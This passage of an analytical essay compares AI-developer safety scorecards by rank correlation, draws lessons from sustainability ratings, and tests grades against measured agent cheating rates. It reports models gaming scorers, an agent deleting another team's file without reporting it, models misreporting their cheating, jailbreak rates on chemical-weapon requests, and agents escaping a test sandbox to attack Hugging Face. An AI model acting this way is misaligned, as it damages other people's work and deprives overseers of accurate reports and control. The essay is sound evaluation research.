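The estimate matters because tiers, like ranks, are relative. Kline and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee that a firm with the best grade is free of bias. Similarly, even if FLI were certain that Anthropic belonged in the top tier, Anthropic would still have a D+ for existential safety.

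## Agreement between scorecards and with measured conduct

The ranges of possible ranks estimate how far another competent panel's order might differ from FLI's. SaferAI and Zach Stein-Perlman have rated many of the same developers, so we can also compare their ratings with FLI's order. Raters could agree with each other and still be wrong about how developers behave. Researchers have begun to measure some of that behaviour directly, for example by counting how often a developer's models cheat.

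### Five developers on three scorecards

These are the scores of the five developers that all three scorecards cover:

| Developer | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI's paper, 2025 | FLI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 17% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 5% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | 3% | 16% | 0.65 |

Anthropic comes first and xAI last on all three scorecards. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, while SaferAI puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind.

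Kendall's tau, the rank correlation used in the report card on employers, is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It runs from -1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five developers form ten pairs. FLI and AI Lab Watch disagree about one pair, so their tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. FLI and SaferAI also disagree about one pair, so their tau is 0.8 too. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI disagree about two pairs, which gives a tau of 0.6.

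Five developers are too few for these seemingly high values to establish much. Five developers can be ranked in 120 possible orders. Compared with any given order, one of these is identical, four differ in the order of one pair, and nine differ in the order of two. A random order would therefore reach a tau of at least 0.8 about 4% of the time and at least 0.6 about 12% of the time.

Most of the agreement also comes from the companies at the top and bottom of the table. Among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alone, FLI's tau is 0.33 with each of the other two scorecards, and half of all random orders would agree at least that closely. Tau between AI Lab Watch and SaferAI is -0.33. Three random orders would have the same companies in first and last place only once in 400 times, so that part of the agreement is hard to attribute to chance.

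Tau ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and two of SaferAI's gaps are only one point. Two more points from SaferAI for Google DeepMind would make its order match FLI's exactly, while two more for OpenAI would lower the tau between the two scorecards to 0.6.

The scorecards also cover different dates. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. FLI's panel criticised the new version for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. But comparing scorecards from closer dates doesn't improve the agreement. FLI's December 2025 edition, which put xAI 0.07 points ahead of Meta, has a tau of only 0.6 with each of the other two scorecards.

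### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta and Google DeepMind differently from the other scorecards, which they attribute to what each scorecard covers. They score only what a developer's framework commits it to do, while the others also count published research and the reports that accompany new models. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents. SaferAI narrowed them partly because developers that publish more would have had an advantage, and partly because a report on one model may describe something the developer never does again.

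When they compared only the commitments, they found that Meta's framework was more explicit about how catastrophes could unfold and more detailed about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They concluded that the scorecards complement each other.

The other two scorecards partly support this explanation. Meta scored 1% and Google DeepMind 29% in AI Lab Watch's risk assessment category, which covers whether developers test their models for dangerous abilities. In FLI's Risk Assessment domain, which covers tests that developers have carried out rather than promised, Meta received a D+ and Google DeepMind a C+. Meta's practice may fall short of its written promises.

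The contrast is sharper for xAI. SaferAI gave it 22% for risk identification, the same as Google DeepMind, and the second-highest score of the 12 developers for modelling how risks could unfold. AI Lab Watch gave it 1% for risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share the results.

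But coverage can't fully explain the disagreement. FLI's Safety Frameworks domain rates the same kind of document as SaferAI and uses SaferAI's indicators, yet the panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, which may account for some of the difference. FLI credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation to its framework, for example, but SaferAI had already credited it for that. The panel probably also weighted the items differently or read the same passages differently. Only one grade step separates the two companies, so one or two experts could have decided their order.

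The disagreement about OpenAI and Google DeepMind has other causes. Google DeepMind leads by 3.6 points on AI Lab Watch. Its higher scores for safety research and planning contribute 2.7 and 1.6 points, together more than the whole lead. OpenAI scored higher on risk assessment and on sharing information about risks, so giving less weight to research and planning could reverse the order. Yet FLI's panel graded OpenAI a step higher than Google DeepMind in Existential Safety, the domain that covers research and planning, so the two scorecards also seem to judge the same subjects differently. A year of new evidence separates the scorecards, including OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow development, which FLI lists as progress.

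### How independent the scorecards are

FLI's agreement with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is weaker evidence because FLI used material from both, although it added newer research and more companies to AI Lab Watch's record. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded danger thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. A mistake in any of this shared material could affect two scorecards.

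We can test how much FLI's direct borrowing matters by leaving out the two domains that contain it, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. In the other four domains, the letter grades average 2.83 for Anthropic, 2.25 for OpenAI, 2.18 for Google DeepMind, 1.15 for Meta and 0.43 for xAI. The order of the companies is unchanged, so FLI's tau with each of the other scorecards is still 0.8.

The scorecards still aren't independent. All three depend mainly on what companies choose to publish, so a company that does careful work in private will score badly on each. The raters also read each other's work. FLI says Stein-Perlman's projects helped inspire its index. An expert who has seen Anthropic at the top of one scorecard may also expect it to top the next.

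### Ratings of corporate sustainability

Investors have used similar ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records for much longer. Several agencies score thousands of companies, which gives researchers far more data than five AI developers can. In 2022, Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon published the best-known comparison, covering six agencies. Correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

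Those are ordinary correlations, which are usually higher than tau for the same data. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a tau of about 0.36. The AI scorecards look more consistent, at 0.6 to 0.8, but they compare a few companies that differ greatly, and raters can more easily agree on the order of Anthropic and xAI than of two typical manufacturers.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also worked out why the agencies disagreed. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

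| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same category differently | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts a category that another leaves out | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies count the same category to different degrees | 6% |

One agency might measure labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases that employees bring. Part of the disagreement from such differences in measurement looked like a halo effect.

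If AI scorecards resemble sustainability ratings, persuading FLI, SaferAI and Stein-Perlman to use the same weights would do little to make their results agree. They would also have to agree on what counts as good evidence for each item. The conflicting ratings of Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks also suggest this, but five developers are far too few to repeat the calculation.

More disclosure might not increase agreement either. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in 2022 that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. One plausible reason is that raters have more to interpret. Experts scoring AI developers might therefore disagree more about Anthropic, which publishes a lot, than about Mistral, which publishes little.

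Disclosure can also influence ratings more than behaviour does. In a study of American investment funds, also from 2022, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that companies' sustainability scores were related to how much they voluntarily disclosed, but not to their carbon emissions or their record of obeying labour and environmental law. AI scorecards could easily have the same weakness because they rely heavily on published documents.

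### How often models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, offers one way to check scorecards against measured conduct. The tracker gives models ordinary tasks to carry out as agents and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

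| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

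These rates are frequencies, so nobody had to choose how to code them as numbers. But the average counts all cheating equally, whether it is deleting a colleague's file or taking a harmless shortcut. The rates are also imprecise enough that the order of the best models is uncertain (Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), though there is little doubt that these models cheat much less than Grok 4.7.

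Cheating rates differ as much within a developer as between developers. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Neon, but Claude Opus 5 cheated more often. Whether Anthropic's models cheat less than Google DeepMind's therefore depends on which models you compare.

A developer's rates can reasonably be reduced to one figure in several ways. The newest model's rate is probably the best guide to the next model's. An average weighted by use shows how often customers encounter cheating. The worst rate among models still on sale shows what the developer is willing to release. If, hypothetically, 70% of Google DeepMind's agent runs used Gemini 3.8 Flash and the rest used Neon, the weighted rate would be 46%, close to Grok 4.7's. FLI avoids the choice by assessing mainly flagship models, so a developer could get a good grade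 even if most of its customers used a cheaper model that behaves much worse.

A different test puts the two leaders in the opposite order. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text without breaking set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, three OpenAI models cheated 11.4 to 14.1% of the time and two Anthropic models 7.8% and 9.1%. If the runs were independent, the gap between the two companies' averages is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The models were earlier ones and the task was of a different kind, and either difference could have reversed the order.

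When the institute later asked the models about their cheating, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Researchers measuring this kind of conduct therefore have to check what a model did instead of relying on its own account.

Cheating is one of the 17 benchmarks in the tracker, and developers do not rank in the same order on all of them. In Gray Swan's test of requests for help with chemical weapons, each attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. But Faisal reports that Google DeepMind's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan publishes each result separately, so it does not have to decide how to weigh a deleted file against help with a chemical attack.

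Gray Swan has commercial ties to some of the companies it tests. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Whether grades predict conduct

The newest models in Gray Swan's table came out in November 2026, five months after FLI stopped collecting evidence, so they allow a small test of whether FLI's scores predict later conduct. The test can include Z.ai as well as the four developers in the table. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Z.ai among the makers of the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Those models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1% of runs, which puts Z.ai between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7.

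FLI's order for these five is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and xAI. The table compares this order with how the five rank on cheating, using GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI throughout.

| Anthropic's model | Google DeepMind's model | Order, from least cheating to most | Tau with FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Z.ai, xAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 4 Neon | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Z.ai, xAI | 0.6 |
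| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, xAI, Google DeepMind | 0.4 |

FLI's scores predict the order well when the newest models are used, but replacing one Google DeepMind model cuts tau to 0.4, which a random order would match or beat about 24% of the time. The newest models are the fairer test of a prediction, but a comparison of five developers on one kind of misconduct is still weak evidence that FLI's grades predict conduct in general.

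Real incidents are harder to use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. A few months later, OpenAI's newest model did best in Gray Swan's test. The two facts are compatible, because OpenAI may have improved its models in between. We also can't calculate a rate from a single incident unless we know how many similar runs ended without one.

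In 2009, Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel tested whether a sustainability rating agency's separate lists of companies' environmental strengths and concerns predicted their later conduct. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more environmental rules. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. If the same is true of AI developers, a buyer would learn more from a record of broken promises than from a well-written policy. FLI's latest report calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

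Counts of cheating can't measure some of what a scorecard rates, such as whether employees can safely report a danger or whether thieves could steal a model. Existential Safety is even harder to measure because it covers plans for systems that don't exist yet. For some of these subjects, researchers could count how often developers keep specific promises, such as publishing test results before each release. Grok 4's missing report would then count as one failure for xAI.

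FLI could then compare each edition's grades with the promises developers kept over the next six months. At the current pace of two editions a year, nine developers would produce 18 comparisons annually. Many would involve the same companies with much the same policies, so it could take years to learn whether a better grade predicts better conduct.
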